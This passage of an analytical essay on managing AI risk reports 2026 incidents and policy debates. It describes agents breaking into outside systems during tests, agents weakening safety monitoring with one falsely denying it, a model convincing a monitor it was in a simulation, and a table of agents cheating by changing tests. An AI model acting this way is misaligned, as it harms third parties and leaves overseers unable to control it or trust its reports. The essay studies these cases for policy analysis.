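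OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate probably makes the system look better than it is, because OpenAI had since improved its monitoring using what it learned about the agents' actions. A monitor built before the incident might have missed some of the agents' activity.

The late May warning that never reached the right people fits Barkett and colleagues' argument about lost information. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI had come to accept such behaviour as normal, since the managers who let testing resume apparently didn't know about the warning. An outside investigation might have settled this, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excludes the weeks when the first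 warning was lost.

### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) announced on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In September the company added a fourth case, from January. All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it had no internet access, but the partner's environment was connected by mistake.

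The exercises were meant to be isolated from the internet, a simple safeguard that Anthropic believes would have prevented all four incidents. Anthropic had also described milder forms of the behaviour in its earlier published reports. These were recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing its task even though this could cause harm, and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation despite strong signs that it was not.

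The severity still surprised Anthropic. Its tests before release had not revealed it, partly because none of them had mixed signs of a real and a simulated environment in an exercise with no permitted solution. Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it wrote that the incidents were closer to operational failures and that the models had believed they were in a simulation, but by September it thought it had been too quick to accept the models' own explanations.

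Monitors can miss such failures. Anthropic ran a monitor designed to detect sabotage and unusually reckless actions on the records of the Mythos 5 case. It flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 percent when Anthropic removed the reasoning. In its reasoning, the model had claimed to be in a simulation, and the monitor accepted that claim too. Newer monitors that Anthropic built to block escapes from test environments caught the behaviour reliably.

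Isolating AI agents from the internet can't be the whole solution, because many useful agents need access to it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test, and that the model took unauthorised actions.

### OpenAI's other cases

In September, researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had been active on a German-language coding wiki since mid-May. The agents had reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents went rogue* cited a Reuters report that OpenAI had known for weeks. OpenAI replied that it had already shared similar cases and that there was no clear standard for reporting such incidents. Fortune (2026) then reported that the agents had reached 12 more websites.

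Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most from May or June. Many therefore happened before OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, and some may share the causes of the Hugging Face break-in. Four days later, OpenAI described two more recent cases, covered by ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. Agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it.

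These two cases are harder to attribute to a missing safeguard, because monitoring was in place and the agents weakened it. OpenAI had foreseen the hazard and already listed "undermining safeguards" among the risks its framework tracked, but it had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour. It suggested that the agents might have been too persistent, which would be less worrying than a deliberate attempt to avoid oversight.

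Nobody can reliably estimate from these cases how often such incidents happen. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public list, warns that companies may have failed to notice or report much more severe ones. Incidents are easy to overlook. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed the fourth case, though a later search of about 481 million found no others as serious. Mandatory reporting would help, but even complete reports would cover only the incidents that someone had detected. Fortune (2026) noted that European law gives developers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the most severe.

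### Ordinary failures, or practice falling behind?

These incidents can be read as ordinary failures. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reported that the companies blamed much of what happened on minor operational mistakes and impossible tasks. Most of the causes would be familiar to a safety engineer from another industry: a contractor set up a test wrongly, a company switched off protections for an experiment, and a warning didn't reach the person in charge. Better practice would have prevented most of the damage without any new science.

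Anthropic's later experiments support this reading. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 case, the model took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, while two newer models did so in about 30 percent. In other tests, Mythos 5 tried to escape its test environment in 59 percent of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in none. Developers can evidently reduce a dangerous tendency, although Anthropic warns that models may behave differently in simulations.

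The other reading is that safety practice is falling behind what AI can do. A badly isolated test was much less dangerous when models could barely use a computer. OpenAI had tested the barrier around its agents, but the agents got past it by combining previously unknown flaws. Nolan (2026) reported that some safety experts thought OpenAI's models might already have crossed the company's red lines. In each case, the developer learned which safeguards it needed only after its models had broken into someone else's systems.

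Both readings are partly right. The hazards were on developers' lists, so these incidents don't show that AI's dangers are wholly unpredictable. But OpenAI couldn't learn from a list how agents would cooperate, and Anthropic couldn't learn from one that a model could persuade a monitor not to raise the alarm. Future incidents should make it clearer which reading is closer to the truth. If most of them happen where a company forgot to run its monitors, better management is the main remedy. If agents keep defeating monitors that are running, companies need better safeguards than they now have. The two October cases are limited evidence for the second possibility.

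### Managing a risk without an estimate

People who think AI's risks are manageable can reply that engineers have always dealt with the unknown. They build in safety margins, monitor for problems and release a new product to a few people before everyone else. These methods don't require exact probabilities, or even a complete list of hazards.

A safety margin works well if developers know roughly how wrong their estimates might be. Under the European code of practice, developers should leave room for models that improve after testing, tests that underestimate them and safeguards that people bypass. A developer that expects danger when a model can complete 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks might add its safeguards at 40 percent. But METR's two estimates of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle differed by a factor of about 25. A margin wide enough to cover that difference would restrict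 models that are almost certainly harmless.

Monitoring can reveal a hazard nobody predicted, but this helps only if there is time to act. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That would have been quick enough to limit the Hugging Face break-in, which unfolded over several days, but not to stop an attack that was over in ten minutes.

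Releasing an AI agent in stages limits the damage while a company learns about its faults. If a new agent has an unknown fault that appears once in 100,000 sessions, a trial of 10,000 sessions has only about a 10 percent chance of revealing it, while a trial of 300,000 has about a 95 percent chance. If each failure costs $1,000, the larger trial is a cheap way to find the fault, causing about $3,000 of damage on average.

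Barkett and colleagues add the useful condition that a company should produce evidence of safety before it moves to each new stage, instead of moving on unless someone proves a danger. The power to stop should also belong to people who are not responsible for the launch. The stages would have to begin inside the laboratory, because the break-ins at Hugging Face and in Anthropic's four cases happened during testing, and a gradual public release would not have prevented them.

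Staged exposure also assumes that an agent will behave later as it does in the trial, which may be false if the agent can tell that it is in a trial. And because the method finds faults by letting some of them happen, it is unsuitable where a single failure could kill thousands of people or put an AI system permanently beyond human control. In those cases a developer would need strong evidence of safety before the first failure, and nobody yet knows how to produce that evidence for loss of control.

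## When does managing a risk require slowing down?

Managing a risk requires slowing down when the residual risk is above the tolerance and no safeguard is ready to reduce it. The risky activity must then wait for a safeguard. An airline that finds a crack in a wing grounds that aircraft until mechanics repair it, while the rest of the fleet keeps flying. Such pauses are an ordinary part of risk management, so people who say AI companies can manage risks without slowing down are predicting that safeguards will usually be ready in time.

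The prediction could fail for a single model that turns out to be more dangerous than its developer had prepared for, which would cause one delay. It could also fail for every model if safety work regularly takes longer than the interval between generations. The developer would then have to either speed up safety work or slow down development.

### Promises to stop

Developers have written the stop rule into their frontier safety frameworks as if-then commitments. At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set.

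Anthropic had made a similar promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since then. These changes matter most for stopping:

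| Version | In effect from | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Kept the promise to pause, but allowed up to six months between full rounds of tests instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Dropped a promise to design the tests for each danger level one level ahead |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Stopped requiring protection against theft by sophisticated insiders at the security level then in preparation |
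| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaced the promise to pause with promises that depend on what competitors do |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Made clear that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate |

Anthropic had good reasons for some of the early changes. It found that testing every three months led its teams to put frequency ahead of quality. The May 2025 change looks worse because it came eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that security level. Anthropic said that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one hardly affected that danger. That may be right, but a company that can change the conditions under which it must stop can avoid stopping without breaking its commitments.

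Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the larger change in version 3.0. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

Anthropic now promises to delay development if it has a clear lead but can't make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or if all its close competitors can make such an argument and it has yet to match them. Neither promise applies when several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless, which is when a pause would be most expensive and perhaps most needed.

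An Anthropic board member defended the company's new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments.

In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports and sets public goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". One goal was to find ways round its own filters for biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic would not have had to stop anything if it had missed this goal, but its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

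Other developers also made conditional promises. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it would halt development if a model reached its highest danger level, until it had specified adequate safeguards. But it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without similar protection. In February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing any model with a critical risk that it could not reduce.

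### When safety work falls behind

A stop rule deals with one unready model at a time. Suppose instead that a developer finishes a new generation every 4 months, and that each generation needs 6 months of safety work. Suppose too that the work on each generation has to build on the findings from the one before, so researchers must finish one before starting the next. With these invented figures, the developer falls steadily behind:

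| Generation | Arrives in month | Safety work ends in month | Work left when the next generation arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 2 months |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 4 months |
| 3 | 8 | 18 | 6 months |
| 4 | 12 | 24 | 8 months |
| 5 | 16 | 30 | 10 months |
| 6 | 20 | 36 | 12 months |

By month 24, six generations have created 36 months of safety work, but researchers have done only 24 months of it. They can't start on the seventh generation until month 36 and won't finish it until month 42, when four newer generations will already exist. If each generation needs s months of safety work and a new one arrives every g months, the backlog after n generations is n × (s − g) months, as long as s is larger than g.

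Short tests never create such a backlog. Longer safety work can also avoid one if a second team can take every other generation, but in this example the second team would have to wait for the first team's findings, so adding it would not help.

The developer has several ways to stop the backlog growing:

- **Do the safety work faster.** At 4 months per generation, the backlog stays at 12 months. At 3 months, it shrinks by a month per generation and takes four years to disappear.
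- **Use AI to help.** If AI makes safety work 50 percent faster, 6 months of work takes 4. But if it speeds up development by the same proportion, a new generation arrives every 2.7 months and the backlog still grows. AI has to help safety work more than it helps development.
- **Lengthen the interval.** With 6 months between generations, safety work keeps up, and the developer produces two generations a year instead of three.

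A single 12-month pause would clear the backlog but not change what caused it, so two years later the developer would be 12 months behind again.

A modest update may need little new safety work. Developers do not disclose how long thorough safety work would take, and nobody else has published figures.

### Amodei's case for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued in effect that such a backlog was forming. He wanted capabilities to improve more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June he had asked for mandatory testing and said AI might later need stricter rules. By September he thought investing in safety was no longer enough.

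Two things had convinced him. One was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which he feared could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The other was the Hugging Face break-in, which he wanted every frontier company to treat as its own.

He still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody had a good answer to "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying their alignment, he wrote, was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he believes that studying them for an extra year or two, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

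This is a good argument about alignment research but a weaker one about other safety work. Companies could have used extra time in 2023 to improve their security, train independent testers and agree on how to report incidents, none of which required a more capable model.

Pacing differs from a halt because training and research continue. To bring it about, Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen in order:

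1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access similar to an employee's, as supervisors do in some banks. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and they examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported Anthropic's immediate commitment to this step.
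2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some agreements of this kind would face legal obstacles and need government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

In Part 2, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, described them in detail:

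1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, test every frontier model. The government can block a model's release, its training or its internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement.
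5. The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle would turn the stop rule into law, and it would cover training as well as release, which matters if a model could become dangerous before it is released. Lifland supports giving the government this power but expects disputes over its use, because the science of risk assessment can't yet settle them. On the overall pace, Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, a limit that doesn't depend on estimates of risk.

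For the speed limit, Amodei suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. It also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes a pause in general releases. Delaying training is more likely to slow research than delaying a release.

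These measures may slow AI less than they appear to. Lifland's group estimated that a 60-to-90-day wait, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement to a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. It estimated that a 14-day wait would cause delays of about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The group put the effect of the later training run at only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continues, though it thought this estimate slightly too low. All these figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

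The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) made a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If six more generations would take AI beyond human control, and all progress stopped during each wait, Anthropic's 14-day waits would delay that point by 84 days in total. The assumption that progress would stop is generous, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait. Häggström wants the company to stop altogether.

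In the backlog example, a 60-day wait would close the gap only if it lengthened the interval between generations by the full two months. Lifland's estimates suggest it would lengthen the interval by much less. Anthropic may soon offer something more definite. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the company was preparing a policy proposal on the speed of research.

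### Is careful work enough?

Amodei's plan assumes that careful companies with somewhat more time can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" and complains that Amodei asserts it without argument. He accepts that sloppy developers make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. Amodei also hopes that a leading company can draw others into a "race to the top" on safety. Mowshowitz objects that staying in the lead also pushes competitors to race faster towards superintelligence.

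The incidents of 2026 do not settle this disagreement. Better isolation and monitoring would have prevented much of the damage, which supports Amodei's position. But those agents were not trying to escape human control permanently, and nobody knows whether the same precautions would work against a much more capable system that was trying to.

If Mowshowitz is right, a developer could follow the best available practice and still find the residual risk too high. The stop rule would then require it to wait for someone to invent a better method, with no way to know how long that would take. Amodei's plan doesn't allow for a delay that open-ended. He accepts that development should stop if nobody can build AI safely, but he and Mowshowitz disagree about how likely that is.

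### Could the extra time be wasted?

Extra time reduces the risk only if people use it to learn something useful. A developer that waits six months and learns nothing faces the same danger when it resumes, and its existing models have run for six more months. If a model has a 1 percent chance each month of causing a disaster, using it for 12 months instead of 6 raises the total chance from about 6 percent to about 11 percent. Amodei acknowledges this, writing that the stakes are "too high for pacing to be an empty exercise".

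The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, built a mathematical model around this problem. He separates the danger of operating an AI system, which adds up month by month, from the danger of advancing to a more capable one, which depends on the size of the advance and not on its speed. He writes the danger at any moment as

hazard = [h + k × speed] × e^(−S).

Here h is the monthly danger of operating the current system, k is the danger of each unit of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Both h and k change as AI becomes more capable. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

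In Gan's example, slowing down usually makes matters worse if safety research adds nothing to S. Cutting the share of computing power used for capability research raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making developers do their research with older AI models raises it by 16.8 points. Amodei's waiting period is a rule of the same kind, though Gan's version lasts 21 months.

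### A risk ceiling and a deadline

Gan mainly asks whether a regulator can promise two things at once: that the risk will stay below a ceiling each month, and that no advance will come more than a year late. The deadline is meant to stop a rival country from taking the lead. His example rests on these assumptions:

- At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at almost every mental task.
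- The probability that people irreversibly lose control of AI during those months is 75 percent. This figure and the 18 months are judgments by Lifland's AI Futures Project.
- Computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, a developer uses 50 percent of it to improve capabilities, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers.
- A month of safety research at that share removes 8.3 percent of all later danger.
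- The ceiling allows about a 4.8 percent chance of catastrophe per month, for three companies together.

The two promises can conflict because safety research takes time. Without any safety knowledge, the danger of merely operating the final system would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the whole reduction takes about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of delay. But if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises. At half the assumed productivity, for example, the halvings take about 34 months.

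That calculation leaves no computing power for building the more capable systems. Gan therefore proposes that the developer first spend a year on safety research alone and then follow its original development path a year late. Its computing power will have quadrupled by then, so following that path will take 12.5 percent of its computers instead of 50 percent, leaving the rest for more safety research. The developer can keep both promises under this plan if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as he assumes.

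At that minimum, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The comparison is slightly uneven because the 75 percent figure uses the full assumed productivity. With that productivity, the probability under Gan's plan is only 2 percent.

Achieving this level of safety leaves customers without service for 30 months. Over five years they lose only 13 percent of the value of AI services, since most of that value comes later, when the systems are far more capable. If the regulator can be sure that safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, customers can lose less under a plan that starts with 7.5 months of safety research and then provides service during development. They lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value and about half of the two-year value, and the remaining risk is 8 percent.

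The more expensive plan is hard to imagine in practice. A company would have no customers for two and a half years while its computing power grew 32-fold, and someone would have to pay for the chips. Gan lists as a limitation his model's assumption that computing power grows regardless of policy.

Gan's results are also relevant to Amodei's view that a pause is more useful once there are capable models to study. In the basic example, the best time for a 12-month pause is at the start, even if safety research becomes three times as productive later. Waiting is better only if early findings also lose much of their value as AI changes. If they lose half their value, the best time to start is month 9, and the remaining risk is 27 percent instead of 30 percent. The example begins with AI that can already do all software engineering, so it can't show whether a pause in 2023 would have been worthwhile.

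These figures depend on the assumptions. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, far below 75 percent. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent and everything else stayed the same, the minimum time for safety research would fall from 17 months to about 6. The two promises would then be much easier to keep, though a stricter ceiling would make them conflict again.

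A monthly ceiling can also sound safer than it is. A risk of 4.8 percent a month for all 30 months would give a total risk of about 77 percent, slightly more than the risk at full speed. Gan's plan has a much lower total risk because the monthly risk stays well below the ceiling for most of that time.

A regulator who had to choose between the promises could keep the ceiling and accept a longer delay. In Gan's example, slowing development just enough to stay within the ceiling means a delay of 12 months if safety research is as productive as he assumes, 25 months if half as productive, and 52 months if a quarter as productive. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of losing control of AI, so a regulator could not say in advance which of those delays the ceiling would require.

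## Will competing companies manage the risks unless they are made to?

Supporters of regulation often argue that speed and safety are compatible, so a law requiring careful work should do little damage to progress. In September 2026, the heads of Nvidia and Meta started from the same premise but argued that most companies will manage to be both fast and safe without a new law or a joint slowdown. Their conclusion follows only if careful companies do at least as well as careless ones.

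### Huang, Zuckerberg and Altman

At the Dreamforce conference in San Francisco on 15 September, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said that a company should pause if it notices that its product is unsafe. Otherwise, he said, companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Huang sees safety primarily as an engineering challenge, according to dpa-AFX's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Safety Is An Engineering Challenge* (2026). On this view, a faulty agent is like a faulty chip, and its maker should find the fault before selling the product.

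TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026) describes an interview in which Huang said that governments should apply the many laws they already have to AI companies, and that careless companies face enormous civil and perhaps criminal liability. He criticized executives who talk as if someone were forcing them to launch untested products. He said "we have to shut the labs down" if they really could not contain their experiments.

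Dina contrasted Huang's advice to go as fast as possible with his earlier remark that companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two are consistent if losing control is rare and obvious, but a company that hasn't noticed a problem won't know to slow down. OpenAI's managers, for example, let testing resume in July because they did not know how much their agents were communicating.

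Zuckerberg made a fuller case in a post on X the same day. He wrote that people won't want agents that don't do what they ask, so "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind", and that companies also face significant liability if their models cause harm. His main example, reported in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), was that Meta had delayed Muse, its personal AI agent, for several months to work on safety and security, without asking competitors to do the same. He also recommended using independent evaluators, and devoting most computing power to serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants a law to limit that race, but Zuckerberg would leave the decision to each company.

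Altman's position lies between theirs. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he had supported Amodei's call for pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators. But at Dreamforce he said a company's commitment to safety should not depend on what others do. *为AI要不要踩刹车吵翻天* ("A furious row over whether AI should brake") (母, 2026) quotes him as saying companies must keep safety ahead of capabilities, and slow down or stop if they can't.

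Zhao (赵), in *Altman：AI行业能够应对安全风险，媒体报道方式令人失望* ("Altman: the AI industry can handle safety risks, media coverage is disappointing"), reported that Altman was also confident the industry could manage the risks without outside compulsion. His model was aviation, which he said had become safe through incident reports, experience and oversight by federal agencies, but that oversight is a form of outside compulsion.

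His principle is also stricter than his company's written promises. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without them, and under Anthropic's current policy, some delays depend on what its competitors do. Companies would have little reason to write such exceptions if they expected the commercial benefits of caution to cover its costs.

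### Which faults do customers punish?

Zuckerberg's argument is strongest for faults that hurt the customer. If an agent deletes a company's files or books the wrong flight, the buyer notices and can switch to another product.

Customers have less reason to object when an AI agent harms someone else. Suppose a shop asks an agent for the lowest price on a part, and the agent breaks into a supplier's database to find it. The shop gets its part cheaply and may never learn how. A customer who uses an agent to commit fraud has no reason to object when it does what he asks.

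*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that market forces add to the pressure lawsuits put on companies when a product injures its buyers, but do too little to discipline companies over catastrophic accidents that injure outsiders. The gravest risks of AI, such as an engineered disease or a loss of control, would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the company responsible.

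Customers also can't reject a model before it goes on sale. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Meta has also disclosed an incident in which a model reached beyond its test environment. The delay to Muse suggests that Meta's incentives work for products, but they evidently did not prevent the failure in testing.

There is also little sign that investors punished OpenAI. In late September, two months after the break-in, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. That was OpenAI's asking price, and the company might have been worth more without the incident.

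### How often do agents cheat?

Cheating on tasks is a good test of the market argument because it directly harms the customer. An agent asked to fix a program might instead change the tests so that the program appears to work.

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
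|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The results at the top of the table support Huang and Zuckerberg. The strongest models on the market, made by OpenAI and Anthropic, rarely cheat, so competition has not stopped the leading companies from fixing this fault, even though no law required them to.

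Two well-known companies at the bottom of the table offer models that cheated in more than half of their runs, which suggests that market discipline is weak or slow. Google evidently knows how to do better, because its Gemini 4 Neon cheated about an eighth as often as its Gemini 3.8 Flash. Buyers may not have known about the difference before Gray Swan published it, or they may have cared more about price. If they didn't know, public test results could make Zuckerberg's argument truer than it is now, and the worst cheating rates should fall over the next year.

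The rates don't predict how often the models cheat in ordinary work, and 25 scenarios can't cover every kind of task. The rates are also weak evidence about harm to outsiders. OpenAI's newest model has the best score, but earlier that year OpenAI's agents were responsible for the most serious break-in.

### Why a careful company might still cut corners

Suppose two companies compete for a market worth $10 billion. If both do the full safety work, each gets half. If only one cuts the work, it gets ahead and takes $8 billion, leaving $2 billion for the other. Each company that cuts the work also causes $6 billion of expected harm: $1 billion to each of the two companies, because an accident would damage trust in both, and $4 billion to everyone else. With these invented figures, the results in billions of dollars are:

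| | B does the safety work | B cuts it |
|---|---|---|
| A does the safety work | A 5, B 5, others 0 | A 1, B 7, others −4 |
| A cuts it | A 7, B 1, others −4 | A 3, B 3, others −8 |

Each company is $2 billion better off if it cuts the work, whatever the other does. So both cut it, and each ends up with $3 billion instead of $5 billion. The public loses $8 billion. This can happen even if managers at both companies understand the danger and would prefer that everyone took care.

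Huang and Zuckerberg would say that the table leaves out angry customers and lawsuits. If these cost a careless company more than $2 billion in total, it would lose money by cutting the work. Lawsuits alone would be enough if courts made the company pay for all $4 billion of the harm to others.

But a court can collect only what the company has. Suppose the $4 billion represents a 1 percent chance of a $400 billion disaster, and the company would go bankrupt after paying $100 billion. Its expected payment is then only $1 billion, so it saves money by cutting the work unless it also loses another $1 billion in business from customers. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Trout adds that companies also have reason to underinvest in safety research because it is expensive at the start and competitors benefit from the findings without paying for them.

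### Three companies in a race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models dangerous AI progress with three competing companies. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on improving capabilities. A faster company is more likely to win a commercial prize, and to win it sooner. Its speed also raises the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three companies, but each company counts only its own loss.

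Gan asks how much another month of delay must reduce the risk of catastrophe before a company accepts it. He measures the risk as accumulated hazard, where 0.12 means about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. A racing company accepts the delay only if it lowers the hazard by at least 0.083. Of that, 0.0025 comes from impatience, 0.005 from ignoring the other companies' losses, and 0.075 from competing for the prize. If one rule set the same pace for all three companies, the last two parts would disappear and the threshold would fall to 0.0025.

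The difference has a large effect on the results:

| Who slows down | Computing power spent on capabilities | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% at each company | 75% |
| One company | 0.06% at that company, 35% at the others | 57% |
| All three, by at most 12 months | 7.7% at each company | 47% |
| All three, with no limit on the delay | 0.06% at each company | 6% |

With no limit on the delay, the dangerous period lasts 69 months instead of 18. If one company slows down alone, risk falls about a quarter as much as it would if all three slowed down equally. This partly supports Altman, since a company can make the world safer whatever its competitors do. But a company that does so alone would give up most of its chance at the prize, so Gan doubts that voluntary promises to slow down would last.

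In the model, if all three companies raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of their computing power, the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54 percent, because they respond to the lower danger by racing faster. With the same increase and a common rule on speed, it falls to about 4 percent.

Gan also considers complete openness, in which every company publishes its discoveries immediately. No company can then get ahead, and they all slow to the same pace as under a common rule. He acknowledges that real releases come with delays, that companies would keep some work private, and that foreign competitors would also benefit.

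The model can't show that competition drives real companies this hard. Gan assumed that they spend half of their computing power on capabilities, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. He also left out revenue from customers, so the model excludes the pressure Zuckerberg relies on. The 75 percent risk is also an assumption. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, a much smaller gain. If it is below about 12 percent, no contest is strong enough to make the companies race as fast as Gan assumed. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, because a company that acts alone bears the full commercial cost of waiting while everyone shares the benefit.

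### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with leaders of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its four layers:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they are aligned, during training as well as use. It looks for dangers involving cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and makes sure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
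2. **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This person or organisation independently assesses the controls.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from all of the above and make sure that the company acts on them.

The accord covers training, where the worst incidents of 2026 began, and divides responsibilities much as Campos and colleagues recommended. It also creates several ways for a warning to reach a company's leaders. Basu noted that, on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The executives might have found it harder to ignore an outside auditor who reported to independent directors.

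But the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. It contains no penalties, and Gan points out that it does not require companies to publish their audits, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company has complied. It also does not limit how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model, companies that follow the accord have as much to gain from racing as before, although better safety work could still lower the risk.

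Basu reported that Amodei called the accord "a start". Sacks, who advises Trump and did not sign the accord, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. The text is compatible with both views, because it mentions that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

### What the state laws add

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. That may tempt companies to promise less, since a developer that has never promised to pause can't break the law by continuing.

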